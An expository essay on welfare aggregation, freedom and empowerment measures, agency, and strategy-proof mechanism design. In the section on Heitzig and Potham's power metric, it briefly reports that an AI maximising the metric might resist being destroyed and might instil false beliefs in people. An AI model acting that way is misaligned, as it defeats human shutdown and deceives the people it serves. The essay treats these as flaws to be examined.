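Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that the Pareto principle, which seems the safest of Arrow's conditions, can conflict with individual liberty. His example has two men, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude's first choice is for nobody to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for Lewd to read it.

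If the only question is whether Lewd reads, Lewd should decide, so "Lewd reads" is better than "nobody reads". If the only question is whether Prude reads, Prude should decide, so "nobody reads" is better than "Prude reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the three judgements form a cycle. Sen's theorem generalises the example by showing that no rule can accept all possible preferences, avoid cycles, respect unanimous preferences and give even two people the final say over one pair of options each.

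One could exclude meddlesome preferences, but a designer cannot stop people from having them. Some critics argue instead that Sen formalised rights badly, because a right gives a person control over what he does, not over how society ranks outcomes. If each man controls his own reading, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, though both would have preferred the reverse. That outcome is Pareto-inefficient, but it's hard to see why anyone should correct it. The two men agree only because each cares so much about what the other reads, so the Pareto principle is the most natural thing to give up here.

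### What Arrow's framework leaves out

Sen concluded from Arrow's theorem that rankings alone contain too little information for judging what is good for a society. Suppose a tax would take money from Peter and give it to Paul. Paul would favour it and Peter would oppose it whether Peter were rich and Paul hungry, or Peter were hungry and Paul wanted another luxury car. A planner who saw only their rankings could not distinguish the two cases.

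Arrow deliberately excluded further information because he held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Sen proved that measuring each person's utility with a von Neumann-Morgenstern function does not remove the impossibility, as long as each person's scale has its own zero and unit. The planner needs a way to compare one person's numbers with another's, and different comparisons permit different rules.

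| What the planner can compare between people | Changes to the numbers that must not affect the result | A rule this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any rescaling, separately for each person | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Levels: who is better off | Any stretching that is the same for everyone | Maximin, which favours the outcome whose worst-off person is best off |
| Differences: who gains more | The same change of unit for everyone, and any change of zero | The sum of utilities |
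| Which side of a common line each person is on | Any stretching that keeps the line at zero | Counting the people below the line, as simple poverty measures do |
| Levels, differences and a common zero | The same change of unit for everyone | Sums that give extra weight to the worse off, such as the sum of square roots |

Maximin is a version of John Rawls's difference principle, though Rawls applied it to resources such as income and wealth, not to utility. Classical utilitarians use the sum of people's utilities. A third well-known rule multiplies the utilities, provided they are all positive. Economists call the product Nash welfare, after John Nash's work on bargaining.

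A case with two people and two outcomes shows how much depends on how utilities are compared between people. Outcome *x* gives them utilities of 10 and 1, and outcome *y* gives them 4 each. Multiplying the second person's utilities by ten, or adding 5 to them, does not change her preferences, even over lotteries.

| Second person's scale | *x* | *y* | Sum | Product | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
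| Original | (10, 1) | (4, 4) | *x*, 11 to 8 | *y*, 16 to 10 | *y*, 4 to 1 |
| Multiplied by ten | (10, 10) | (4, 40) | *y*, 44 to 20 | *y*, 160 to 100 | *x*, 10 to 4 |
| Original plus 5 | (10, 6) | (4, 9) | *x*, 16 to 13 | *x*, 60 to 36 | *x*, 6 to 4 |

Adding people's utilities requires a common unit, multiplying them requires a zero point for each person, and maximin requires a common scale of levels. Expected utility theory supplies none of these, so the planner has to get whichever one the rule requires from another source.

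The product is attractive because it avoids comparing units, and its zero has a clear meaning in Nash's bargaining theory, where it is what each person gets if the talks fail. But adding 5 to all the second person's numbers is equivalent to making her fallback worse by 5, and the product then switches from *y* to *x*, the outcome she likes less. Someone would therefore get a worse deal because her fallback is worse, which may be a good prediction of how people bargain but is a poor account of what they deserve.

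### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that the sum has a special justification. He assumed that each person's preferences over lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility, that society's ranking of lotteries obeys them too, and that society respects unanimous preferences. In the strong form of this last condition, if a lottery is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it is better for society. From these premises he derived that society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum,

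*W*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*),

where the *u*ᵢ are the individuals' von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities and the weights *w*ᵢ are positive.

If two lotteries give everyone the same expected utilities, everyone is indifferent between them, and so is society. Society's value for a lottery therefore depends only on the individual expected utilities. A coin toss between *x* and *y* gives the two people expected utilities of 7 and 2.5, halfway between their utilities for the two outcomes. Because society also obeys expected utility theory, its value for the coin toss must be halfway between its values for *x* and *y*. The same holds for every other lottery, and only a weighted sum of individual utilities has this property.

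Harsanyi's theorem rules out both maximin and the product as ways of ranking lotteries by people's expected utilities, but it does not determine the weights. On the original scales, *x* is better than *y* if the second person's weight is less than twice the first's, and worse if it is more than twice.

The premises are also more open to dispute than they look. Suppose two patients need the only dose of a drug, and it would be equally good for either to have it. If society's preferences satisfy the independence axiom, tossing a coin is exactly as good as giving the dose to one of them outright, though many people would think the coin toss fairer. Peter Diamond raised an objection of this kind in 1967. Unanimous preferences can also be misleading. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning, but it doesn't follow that the duel is good for them both.

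Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem need not measure well-being. Utilitarians want the greatest sum of well-being, whereas a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function represents how a person chooses among risks. Suppose well-being runs from 0 to 100, and everyone is so cautious that they are indifferent between a certain 25 and an even chance of 0 or 100. The square root of well-being, divided by 10, is a utility function that fits this caution. If one policy gives two people a well-being of 36 each and another gives them 100 and 0, the first has the larger sum of utilities (1.2 against 1), but the second has the larger sum of well-being (100 against 72). Harsanyi's theorem would then support a rule that a classical utilitarian rejects.

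In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves replies that the objection assumes a precise quantity of well-being that may never have existed. She suggests that before decision theory, the meaning of "well-being" was too imprecise to determine whether the step from 0 to 25 was as large as the step from 25 to 50. If she is right, Harsanyi was entitled to settle the question using lotteries, and the dispute is about the meaning of a word. But a policymaker who hears that a design maximises total well-being may not realise that the total depends on people's attitudes to risk.

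Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, accept that well-being needs an independent definition. They begin with a utilitarian who already has a measure of well-being and ranks riskless outcomes by its sum across people. They then assume that her ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. Given some technical assumptions, her measure must then agree with von Neumann-Morgenstern utility apart from its zero and unit, and anyone else who accepts the conditions must use a weighted sum of the same measures. This result depends heavily on the assumption about lotteries. In the example of the cautious people, no such extension exists, so the utilitarian would have to overrule their preferences about risk or abandon expected utility theory. Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that they have not shown the weights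 to be equal.

John Broome and Mathias Risse offer a further reply that appeals to the formal theory of measurement. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that they identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not find their proposal convincing on normative grounds.

### Grounds for comparing people

All these rules need comparisons between people, and economists and philosophers have proposed several ways to make them.

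If utility is pleasure, each person has direct access only to their own. Parents and doctors compare other people's pleasures and pains all the time, and often agree, but they rely on assumptions about human nature that observing behaviour cannot establish. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same problem within a single person, and comparing two people makes it harder.

If utility is the satisfaction of preferences, one can compare people mechanically by scoring everyone's least preferred option 0 and their favourite 1, but the results are often arbitrary. If one person prefers *x* to *y* and another prefers *y* to *x*, each outcome totals 1 and they tie. Adding a third outcome, *z*, can break the tie even though neither person would choose it. If the first person ranks *z* between *x* and *y*, and the second likes it far less than either, the second person's score for *x* might rise from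 0 to 0.9, so that *x* wins by 1.9 to 1. Daniel Hausman has argued that such scores are also unattractive as a moral standard. If one person is content with cheap food and another only with caviar, it isn't obviously fair to count them as equally well off when each has what he likes.

In Harsanyi's other theorem, an impartial observer considers what she would want if she had an equal chance of being anyone in society. She has to compare being one person under *x* with being another under *y*, and two careful observers may disagree about that comparison. They may also disagree about how to choose without knowing who they will be. Rawls started from a similar thought experiment and arrived at maximin.

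Comparisons of income, health or other resources are easier to defend in public, because anyone can check them, and they avoid much of the trouble with expensive tastes. But somebody must decide which goods to compare and how much each counts. Two people with the same income can also lead very different lives if one has a costly illness.

Voters can supply some comparable information if they grade options instead of ranking them. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki propose giving each option its median grade, so that grades of A, B, B, E and E produce a B. Ranking options by their median grades satisfies the analogues of Arrow's conditions, and Arrow came to see promise in grading late in life. Median grades are also strategy-proof for voters who want each option's final grade to be as close as possible to their own, but not for voters who care which option wins. Grades help only if they mean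 roughly the same to everyone. Michael Morreau has shown that an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies if one voter's A is another's C.

None of these grounds has general acceptance. Even so, most social choice theorists no longer think Arrow's theorem settles the question, and researchers have used comparable measures of welfare in health economics and in proposals to improve cost-benefit analysis. Rough comparisons can also be enough for a planner. If she is confident only that one unit on the second person's original scale is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 units on the first person's, she knows that *x* has the larger total, because *y* has the larger total only when the ratio is above 2. This method resembles the use of several utility functions for a person who cannot rank every option, and it too can leave options unranked, as it does here when the range includes 2.

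### Exact properties and moral choices

Many properties that people want from a social decision can be stated exactly. For example, an allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Marc Fleurbaey has shown that a planner who wants to favour envy-free allocations must give up Arrow's independence condition. She has to know whether anyone would prefer another person's basket in order to compare two ways of dividing some fruit.

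Precise definitions can still differ from the ordinary meanings of words. If one member of a three-person committee always adopts his neighbour's opinions, the two of them win every majority vote. He therefore meets Arrow's definition of a dictator, although he controls nothing. Arrow's unrestricted domain condition excludes this case by requiring the voting rule to work even when everyone disagrees with him, but a designer who checked only the definition of a dictator could reject a democratic committee.

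A theorem that Deschamps and Gevers published in 1978 shows that exact properties can narrow the choice to two kinds of rule. It applies when the planner can compare both levels and differences of utility between people. She requires a complete ranking of outcomes for every possible combination of utilities, respect for unanimous preferences in the strong form, independence, and equal treatment of all individuals. She also requires that people who are indifferent do not affect the result, and that a person who will be best off anyway does not always get his way. The first kind of rule that meets these requirements ranks outcomes by the sum of utilities, except perhaps when the sums are equal. The second, called leximin, looks first at the worst-off person and turns to the next worst-off only to break ties.

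With the original utilities, the sum is higher for *x*, but leximin ranks *y* higher. To choose between them, the planner has to make a moral judgement about whether a gain of 3 for the person with less justifies a loss of 6 for the person with more.

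## Can agency or freedom be measured well enough to be a design goal?

A designer has to decide what the utilities measure before choosing between the sum and leximin. If they measure how far people get what they want, a family that has learnt not to want a place at a good school may count as no worse off than a family that has one. The designer could instead measure what each family is able to do, and leave the family to decide how to use that ability.

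Sen began to argue for this in the 1970s, against theories that judge policies by utility alone or by resources alone. His approach judges them by people's capabilities, which *The Capability Approach* (Robeyns and Byskov, 2025) defines as the things people can do and be if they so choose, such as being well nourished, getting married or travelling. A person who fasts and a person who starves eat equally little, but only the person who fasts could choose to eat. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) gives the example of Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. On the usual economic view, it makes no difference whether she chooses it from a wide range of good careers or has no other career open to her. On Sen's view, she has more freedom in the first case, even though she ends up in the same job.

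Robeyns and Byskov describe the capability approach as a flexible framework, not a precise theory of well-being. A theory of justice based on it must also specify which capabilities matter and how society should distribute them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* calls these the "metric" and the "rule". Martha Nussbaum supplies both. She derives a list of ten central capabilities from human dignity, including bodily integrity and the use of the imagination, and wants constitutions to guarantee everyone a threshold level of each. Sen thinks the members of a society should select the capabilities themselves through public discussion.

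Levine, in *introducing the Capabilities Approach*, defends a single list of capabilities for all cultures. Anyone who rejects an item should argue for an alternative, he says, because a disagreement about the list is a disagreement about the human good. That is a fair reply to a critic, but a designer needs to know what to do while the disagreement continues. *Public Reason and the Central Human Capabilities* (2025) finds an ambiguity in Nussbaum's own defence, which treats the list as a set of moral principles but also appeals to a consensus among people with different outlooks. A list could satisfy one of these standards without the other. Sen's answer avoids imposing a list, but it requires a collective decision, with the difficulties of combining people's judgements.

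This dispute explains much of agency's appeal to designers who distrust any fixed account of the good. They hope to measure how much people can do and to avoid judging what is worth doing.

### Counting options

The simplest measure is the number of options a person has. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms leave no alternative to it:

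- No choice: any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom.
- Strict monotonicity: a choice between two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets never changes which of them offers more freedom.

Suppose a commuter owns a blue car, and the town could give her either a second, identical car or a train service. The second car alone and the train alone would each leave her no choice, so by the first axiom they offer equal freedom. By independence, they still offer equal freedom when her first car is added to each set, so the second blue car adds exactly as much to her freedom as the train. Repeating this argument one option at a time shows that any two sets of the same size offer equal freedom, and strict monotonicity then ranks larger sets above smaller ones.

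Pattanaik and Xu call the result the "naive principle of simply counting". The no-choice axiom is easy to defend if freedom means having a choice, since someone who can only drive has no more choice than someone who can only take the train. Independence is more doubtful. The first blue car nearly duplicates the second but not the train, so there is no reason to expect it to add the same amount of freedom to both sets. If freedom were measured by counting options, running one bus under two route numbers would count as an increase in freedom.

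### Which options add something?

One repair is to reward variety. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe developed an approach in which the designer assigns weights to the attributes of options and counts each attribute once, however many options share it. If road travel and rail travel each have a weight of 3, and the peculiarities of each vehicle have a weight of 0.1, two blue cars score 3.2 and a car and a train score 6.2. This gives the right answer for the commuter, but only because the designer already thought that the difference between road and rail matters more than that between two number plates. Weights for speed, cost or wheelchair access would be harder to agree on.

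Another repair brings preferences back. Valuing a set only by its best option would make Jill's unchosen careers worth nothing, so *Notes on Effective Freedom* (Foster, 1993) uses several preference orderings, any of which might turn out to be the person's own when they choose. One set offers at least as much freedom as another if, on every ordering, its best option is at least as good as the other's. By this test, the second blue car adds nothing, and the train adds something if at least one ordering ranks it above the car.

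The measure depends on which preference orderings the designer includes. If there is only one, the measure reduces to the value of the best option. If the designer includes every conceivable ordering, every option is the best on some ordering, and Foster's way of completing the ranking leads back to counting options. Pattanaik and Xu later suggested including the preferences that a reasonable person might have. The designer then has to judge what someone could reasonably want, which is less contentious than judging what is good for everyone but is the same kind of judgement.

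Even with that settled, comparisons can form a cycle. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call an option essential if removing it would reduce a person's freedom. Under their axioms, one compares two sets by combining them and counting the essential options that each contributes. For example, three slow buses might each suit some reasonable traveller, while everyone would prefer a train to any of the buses. Some travellers would prefer a taxi to everything else, and others a cycle path. The three buses then rank above the taxi and cycle path, by three essential options to two, and the taxi and cycle path rank above the train by two to one. But the train ranks above the buses by one to nothing, because no bus is essential once there is a train. This cycle is like the neighbours' cycle over the park, the pool and the workshop, except that only one person's freedom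 is at stake.

### Empowerment

Computer scientists have tried to measure agency without mentioning goals at all. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment, which they described, as *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) reports, as "how much control or influence" an agent has. They treat a person's actions as signals and the later state of the world as what arrives at the other end. Empowerment is the largest amount of information the actions could carry:

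*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*).

Here *I*(*A*; *S*) is the amount, in bits, that someone who saw the later state *S* would learn on average about the actions *A*, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions, including random ones. A driver at a fork who can reach either of two towns has an empowerment of 1 bit, and with four towns she would have 2. If the road is icy and the car goes the wrong way one time in ten, the 1 bit falls to

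1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53.

Empowerment is zero if the car slides at random, so the measure depends on how reliable the options are as well as how many there are. It also has some connection with how people experience control. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and did better when their empowerment was high.

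The second blue car is still a problem, because it adds to the commuter's empowerment if the description of the later state includes which car she drove, but not if it includes only where she is. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses the term "sensor" for the part of the future that an agent seeks to control. Choosing the sensor is much like choosing the attributes in a measure of variety.

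*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how far a person's influence over her surroundings can diverge from her ability to reach her goals. A robot can arrange her surroundings in two ways. In the first, she can flip any one of seven switches, or none, at each of three steps, but she cannot reach any of her four possible goals. There are 8³ = 512 possible histories, so her empowerment is 9 bits. In the second, the switches are dead, but she can reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or do nothing. This allows only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits, so a designer who maximised empowerment would choose the first arrangement.

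They also examine a measure of how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. It ignores whether she succeeds. In their example, she attains whichever of two goals she pursues 90 per cent of the time, and the measure is 0.9 bits. If pursuing each goal delivers the other instead, the measure is still 0.9 bits, even though she never gets what she wanted. Heitzig also co-authored a rival measure based on goals, but anyone can check these examples by hand.

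### A score for a whole society

The measures so far apply to one person at a time, usually with a fixed set of options. In a society, what one person can do depends on what others are trying to do. The essay *Is democracy the optimal algorithm for collective freedom?* uses parking to make the point: whether a driver can take the last space depends on whether somebody else wants it. The essay concludes that a score for an individual measures the wrong thing, and proposes a single score for the whole society:

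1. Take one combination of goals, with one goal for each person.
2. Find an equilibrium of the game in which each person pursues only their own goal.
3. Multiply together everyone's chances of success in that equilibrium.
4. Repeat for every possible combination of goals and add up the results.

In symbols, *K* = Σ*ᵧ* ∏*ᵢ* *P*(*gᵢ* | *σᵧ*), where *gᵢ* is person *i*'s goal in the combination *γ* and *σᵧ* is the equilibrium. The best mechanism is the one with the highest *K*. The essay concedes that nobody could calculate *K* for a real society and recommends studying toy cases.

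Suppose there are two drivers and two parking places, left and right, each with room for one car. Each driver's goal is to park in a particular place. If they want the same one, the town can either hold a lottery or always let the first driver have it.

| Goals | Chances with a lottery | Product | Sum | Chances with fixed priority | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First left, second right | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
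| First right, second left | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both left | ½, ½ | ¼ | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both right | ½, ½ | ¼ | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 2.5 | 6 | | 2 | 6 |

The lottery scores 2.5 and fixed priority scores 2. If the two chances in each row are added instead of multiplied, both rules score 6. The same number of drivers get the place they want under either rule, so the lottery scores higher only because the chances are multiplied.

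The essay acknowledges this, noting that the product is Nash welfare, which favours equal chances. But it also describes success as everyone succeeding, and says that the product gives the probability of that, which is true only if the successes are independent. Two drivers who both want the left place can never both have it, so the probability of joint success is zero with or without a lottery, and both rules score 2 on that definition. Preferring the lottery is a reasonable judgement about fairness, but it does not follow from the idea of a society's capacity to achieve goals.

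The second step has a gap too, because a game can have several equilibria. Suppose both drivers would be happy with either place, they choose at the same moment, and the loser of any clash has to leave. If the first goes left and the second goes right, both are certain to park and the product is 1. Picking sides at random is also an equilibrium, but then they clash half the time, each parks with probability 3/4, and the product is 9/16. The formula doesn't specify which equilibrium to use. A cautious designer could use the worst one, but people's agency depends partly on their habits, since a local custom that the first driver goes left would secure the better equilibrium without any change in the rules.

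The total also depends on how finely the designer divides up the goals. Suppose the town can afford a lottery at only one of the two places and will use fixed priority at the other. The score is 2.25 wherever it puts the lottery. Now suppose the designer splits the goal of parking on the left into parking there facing the wall and parking there facing the road, and whoever gets the place can do either. Four of the nine combinations of goals are then clashes on the left and only one is a clash on the right, so a lottery on the left scores 5 and a lottery on the right scores 4.25, although nothing in the car park has changed. The second blue car raised the same problem. Treating all goals equally doesn't solve it, because the designer must first decide what counts as one goal.

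Harmful goals are a more serious difficulty. The measure multiplies people's chances of achieving their goals, so any rule that makes one person's goal impossible scores zero for that combination of goals, and a ban can never score higher there than permission. Suppose a driver wants to be at work in ten minutes, which he can manage only by speeding, and a pedestrian wants to cross the road safely, which she manages 80 per cent of the time if he speeds. Without a speed limit the product is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and with an enforced limit it is 0 × 1 = 0. The essay replies that a society that allows reckless driving will get a lower score because a reckless driver lowers everyone else's chances, but for this combination of goals it gets a higher one. Similarly, a would-be murderer and a victim who wants to live are formally in the same position as two drivers who want the same place. Tossing a coin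 between them scores 0.25, while a law that protects the victim scores zero.

Adding the chances instead would favour the speed limit once more than five pedestrians were at risk, but the sum would be the same for the parking lottery and fixed priority. The designer could also exclude murder and reckless driving as goals. That is surely right, but it requires a list of goals that deserve to count, and the framework was attractive because it seemed not to need one.

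### Heitzig and Potham's measure of power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, developed a more careful measure, which they revised in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They meant it as an objective for an AI system that does not know what people currently want, but a designer can apply the same formulas to a set of rules. For each goal a person might have, *C* is the probability that she would attain it if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. Her power is

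*I* = log₂ Σ *C*^*ζ*,

with the sum running over her possible goals. An exponent *ζ* above 1 rewards reliability. With *ζ* = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, each with two different possible results, has log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0. The power of the whole group is

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξI*),

where the sum runs over people, and a larger *ξ* gives more protection to those with the least power.

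Heitzig and Potham find each person's chances by averaging over the goals that other people might have. This answers the essay's objection to individual scores, since a driver has a perfectly good average chance of getting the left place even if it depends on who else turns up. In the parking example, give each driver the third possible goal of not parking at all, because the goals have to cover every outcome. Let the three goals be equally likely and ignore the discount. With *ζ* = 2 and *ξ* = 1, the results are:

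| Rule | First driver's power | Second driver's power | Group's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 1.26 | 1.26 | 0.26 |
| Fixed priority | 1.58 | 0.92 | 0.21 |

The lottery again wins because of a judgement about fairness, since the two drivers' powers add up to about 2.5 bits under either rule. Here the parameter *ξ* sets that judgement, so anyone can see it and change it. Suppose everyone starts with 1 bit of power. At *ξ* = 1, no gain to one other person, however large, can make up for reducing someone to 0, and at *ξ* = 2, no gain to three others can. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this degree of aversion to inequality may seem extreme.

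The measure also does better on the other tests. The 2025 version assumes people have fixed beliefs about how others will behave, so the designer doesn't have to select an equilibrium but does need a realistic model of behaviour. A ban no longer reduces the score to zero, because each person has many possible goals. Suppose the driver has four goals, one of which requires speeding, and each pedestrian has four goals that all require crossing the road. With the same parameters as before, the speed limit increases the group's power if there are at least four pedestrians. The goal that requires speeding still counts as much as any other, but it no longer overrides the rest.

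How to divide up goals remains a problem. Heitzig and Potham define a goal as a set of states of the world. They reject single states as too specific, partly because the measure would then behave badly whenever someone described the world in more detail. But a designer who split one set into two would still give it more weight. They also warn that a poor choice of goals could lead to "wishful thinking".

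Heitzig and Potham's model allows for human error. People make more mistakes with long menus, so the model has a best number of options, about (*e*^*β* − 1)/(*ζ* − 1), where *β* measures how reliably a person picks what she wants. With *β* = 2 and *ζ* = 2, that is about six. Puppe and Xu, by contrast, regard it as uncontroversial that adding options never reduces freedom.

Other consequences are less welcome. Heitzig and Potham expect that a system maximising their measure would usually prevent people from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if true ones would make their goals harder to achieve. A public authority with the same objective would have a reason to entrench itself and to mislead citizens for their own benefit. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach, and leave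 tests with real people to future work.

Using such measures to check a proposal is safer than designing to maximise them. If drivers' behaviour is predictable, and a third parking place would make some drivers more likely to attain a goal on anyone's list and no driver less likely to attain any, then all the measures based on attaining goals favour it. Most real disputes are about proposals that help some people attain their goals but make it harder for others, and whether the measures favour those proposals depends on the list of goals and on *ξ*.

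### What counts as an agent?

All the formulas also start from a list of agents. One way to draw up that list is to use Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which counts a system as an agent if one can usefully understand its behaviour as an attempt to achieve some objective. But almost anything can fit some objective, just as a rock that happens to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water.

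*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change how it chooses if its actions came to have different effects. This excludes the rock, which would stay the same in a wider pipe, but can include a mouse. Suppose the mouse is on an icy floor where it can go left or right, but slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter reverses the odds on the cheese and the mouse has time to learn this, it starts going left.

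Kenton and colleagues make this exact with a causal model in which every variable has a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how it responds to its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its decision rule. If changing the mechanism that places the cheese changes the decision rule, the choice is a decision and the cheese is part of the mouse's goal. Whether something counts as an agent can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. A thermostat by itself is not an agent, because it does not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but the thermostat together with its designers is one, because they would have built it differently for such a heater.

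*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues' method assumes that some variables represent agents' utilities, and that it can find an agent in one causal model and none in another that is essentially the same, because only the first includes mechanism variables. The paper instead proposes measuring how goal-directed a system is, based on how well one can predict its behaviour by supposing that it has a goal. A measure of degree fits people better, since the same person may act very purposefully at work and out of habit at home.

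Firms qualify as agents on the causal definition. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a firm changes its prices when it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price. Many households and committees would qualify too. But a group can adapt without a settled aim. The neighbours who voted in a cycle would respond if the pool became more expensive, yet they have no ranking of the park, the pool and the workshop that anyone could treat as the group's goal. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could measure the collective power of every group as well as every individual, but do not develop the idea.

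The causal test shows whether something behaves as an agent, not whether its goals should count. A newborn baby might do worse on it than a hedge fund. The test also allows one agent to be part of another, as when a couple make up a household or an owner runs a company. Suppose the first driver owns a delivery company, and the town counts the company as a third participant that succeeds whenever she does. If both drivers want the left place and she gets it with probability *p*, the society-wide score for that clash is now *p* × *p* × (1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 2/3. The lottery that was fair with two agents is no longer the best one, because she should now get the place twice as often as her neighbour.

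## Which theory of decision should a design assume its participants follow?

A designer who knows who the agents are and what they want still has to predict what they will do, which requires an assumption about how people choose. Designers usually make this assumption by picking a solution concept, which in game theory is a rule for predicting how people will play a game.

Bayesian equilibrium requires strong assumptions about participants. In the earlier example of a buyer and a seller who each name a price, a buyer who values the object at 0.6 bids about 0.48. That is her best bid only if she wants the largest expected gain, considers every seller's value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and expects the seller to inflate his price exactly as the equilibrium formula prescribes. If she expected him to ask for his true value, her best bid would be 0.40. If she expected him to follow the formula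 but disliked risk, she would bid more than 0.48 to improve her chance of trading. A designer who relies on the equilibrium makes all these assumptions about her and similar ones about the seller.

Dominant strategies require much less, because they are best whatever the others do. Under the pivotal rule or deferred acceptance, a cautious person, a gambler, someone who makes Allais's choices and someone with no idea what the others will report all have the same reason to report honestly. Shengwu Li lists other advantages in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017), including that participants gain nothing by spying on one another and that the outcome depends little on their beliefs about one another's beliefs. A designer who insists on strategy-proofness therefore seems able to ignore disputes about rational choice.

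The design still assumes that participants recognise that honesty is best, though many do not, and that the reasoning for honesty is correct, which some decision theorists dispute.

### Misreporting without any benefit

In 2014 Israel began using a version of deferred acceptance to assign graduate places in psychology. Some programmes offer places both with and without a scholarship, and applicants rank the two separately. The largest scholarships paid slightly more than the median Israeli salary and had no conditions attached. Hardly anyone would prefer the same place without the money, so researchers can detect some applicants' false rankings without otherwise knowing their preferences.

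*“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, by Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, examined the 704 preference lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place on a programme that also offered funded places. In 137 of them (19.5 per cent), the applicant ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out, even though every email from the matching system had advised applicants to report their true preferences. Two of the three researchers had proposed the new system, so they had little reason to exaggerate its faults.

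Some of these lists have an innocent explanation. Applicants who found long lists a nuisance might have left places out, but that would not explain the 73 lists that put the two places in the wrong order. An applicant who is certain she won't win a scholarship loses nothing by ranking it last, because a dominant strategy sometimes does only as well as the alternatives. This fits the finding that applicants whom no programme would accept were twice as likely to misreport. But Hassidim and colleagues estimate that a non-negligible number did lose funding through their lists. In a survey, applicants often said they had hoped to improve their chances of admission, which such a list cannot do under deferred acceptance.

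Only 29 of the 53 people in that survey who had submitted such a list admitted it, so surveys probably underestimate the problem. This matters for interpreting a second survey. *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2016) reports a 2012 survey of 579 students at 23 American medical schools who had just submitted their lists to the residency match, which assigns new doctors to hospital training posts. The match is not quite strategy-proof, but simulations suggest that at most nine of its 20,000 or more applicants could have gained by misreporting in any year studied.

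In the survey, 17 per cent of the students said their list was not their true order of preference, but only 5 per cent said they had chosen it strategically. Another 11 per cent gave other reasons, often to do with family or location. Some of them may have meant only that they would have preferred a different hospital if they had no partner to consider. The 5 per cent figure is therefore better evidence of misunderstanding than the 17 per cent figure. Strategic misreporting was more common among students with weaker academic records and among those entering competitive specialties.

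In *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek observed misreporting directly instead of relying on what students said about their own lists. Immediately after the real match, they gave 1,714 medical students a similar matching task, with rewards that depended on the result. Most students reported their preferences honestly, as the theory predicts, but 23 per cent did not, even though they had just been through a process that came with a great deal of advice and mattered enormously to them.

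### Making honesty obvious

Li's explanation is that strategy-proof mechanisms differ in how hard it is to see that honesty is best. In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values the object at $10. Bidding $11 instead of $10 makes a difference only if the highest rival bid is between those amounts, and then she pays more than the object is worth to her. To see this, she must compare the two bids separately for each bid a rival might make, which economists call contingent reasoning. If she considers the possible outcomes of each bid without matching them to the same rival bid, $11 looks attractive, because she might win at a low price with $11 and might lose with $10.

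In an ascending clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left, and that bidder wins at the current price. If everyone bids sensibly, the result is the same as in a second-price sealed-bid auction, but the reasoning is easier. A bidder who values the item at $10 gets nothing by quitting below that price, and she cannot lose money by staying in with a plan to quit at $10. Above $10, she can only lose by staying.

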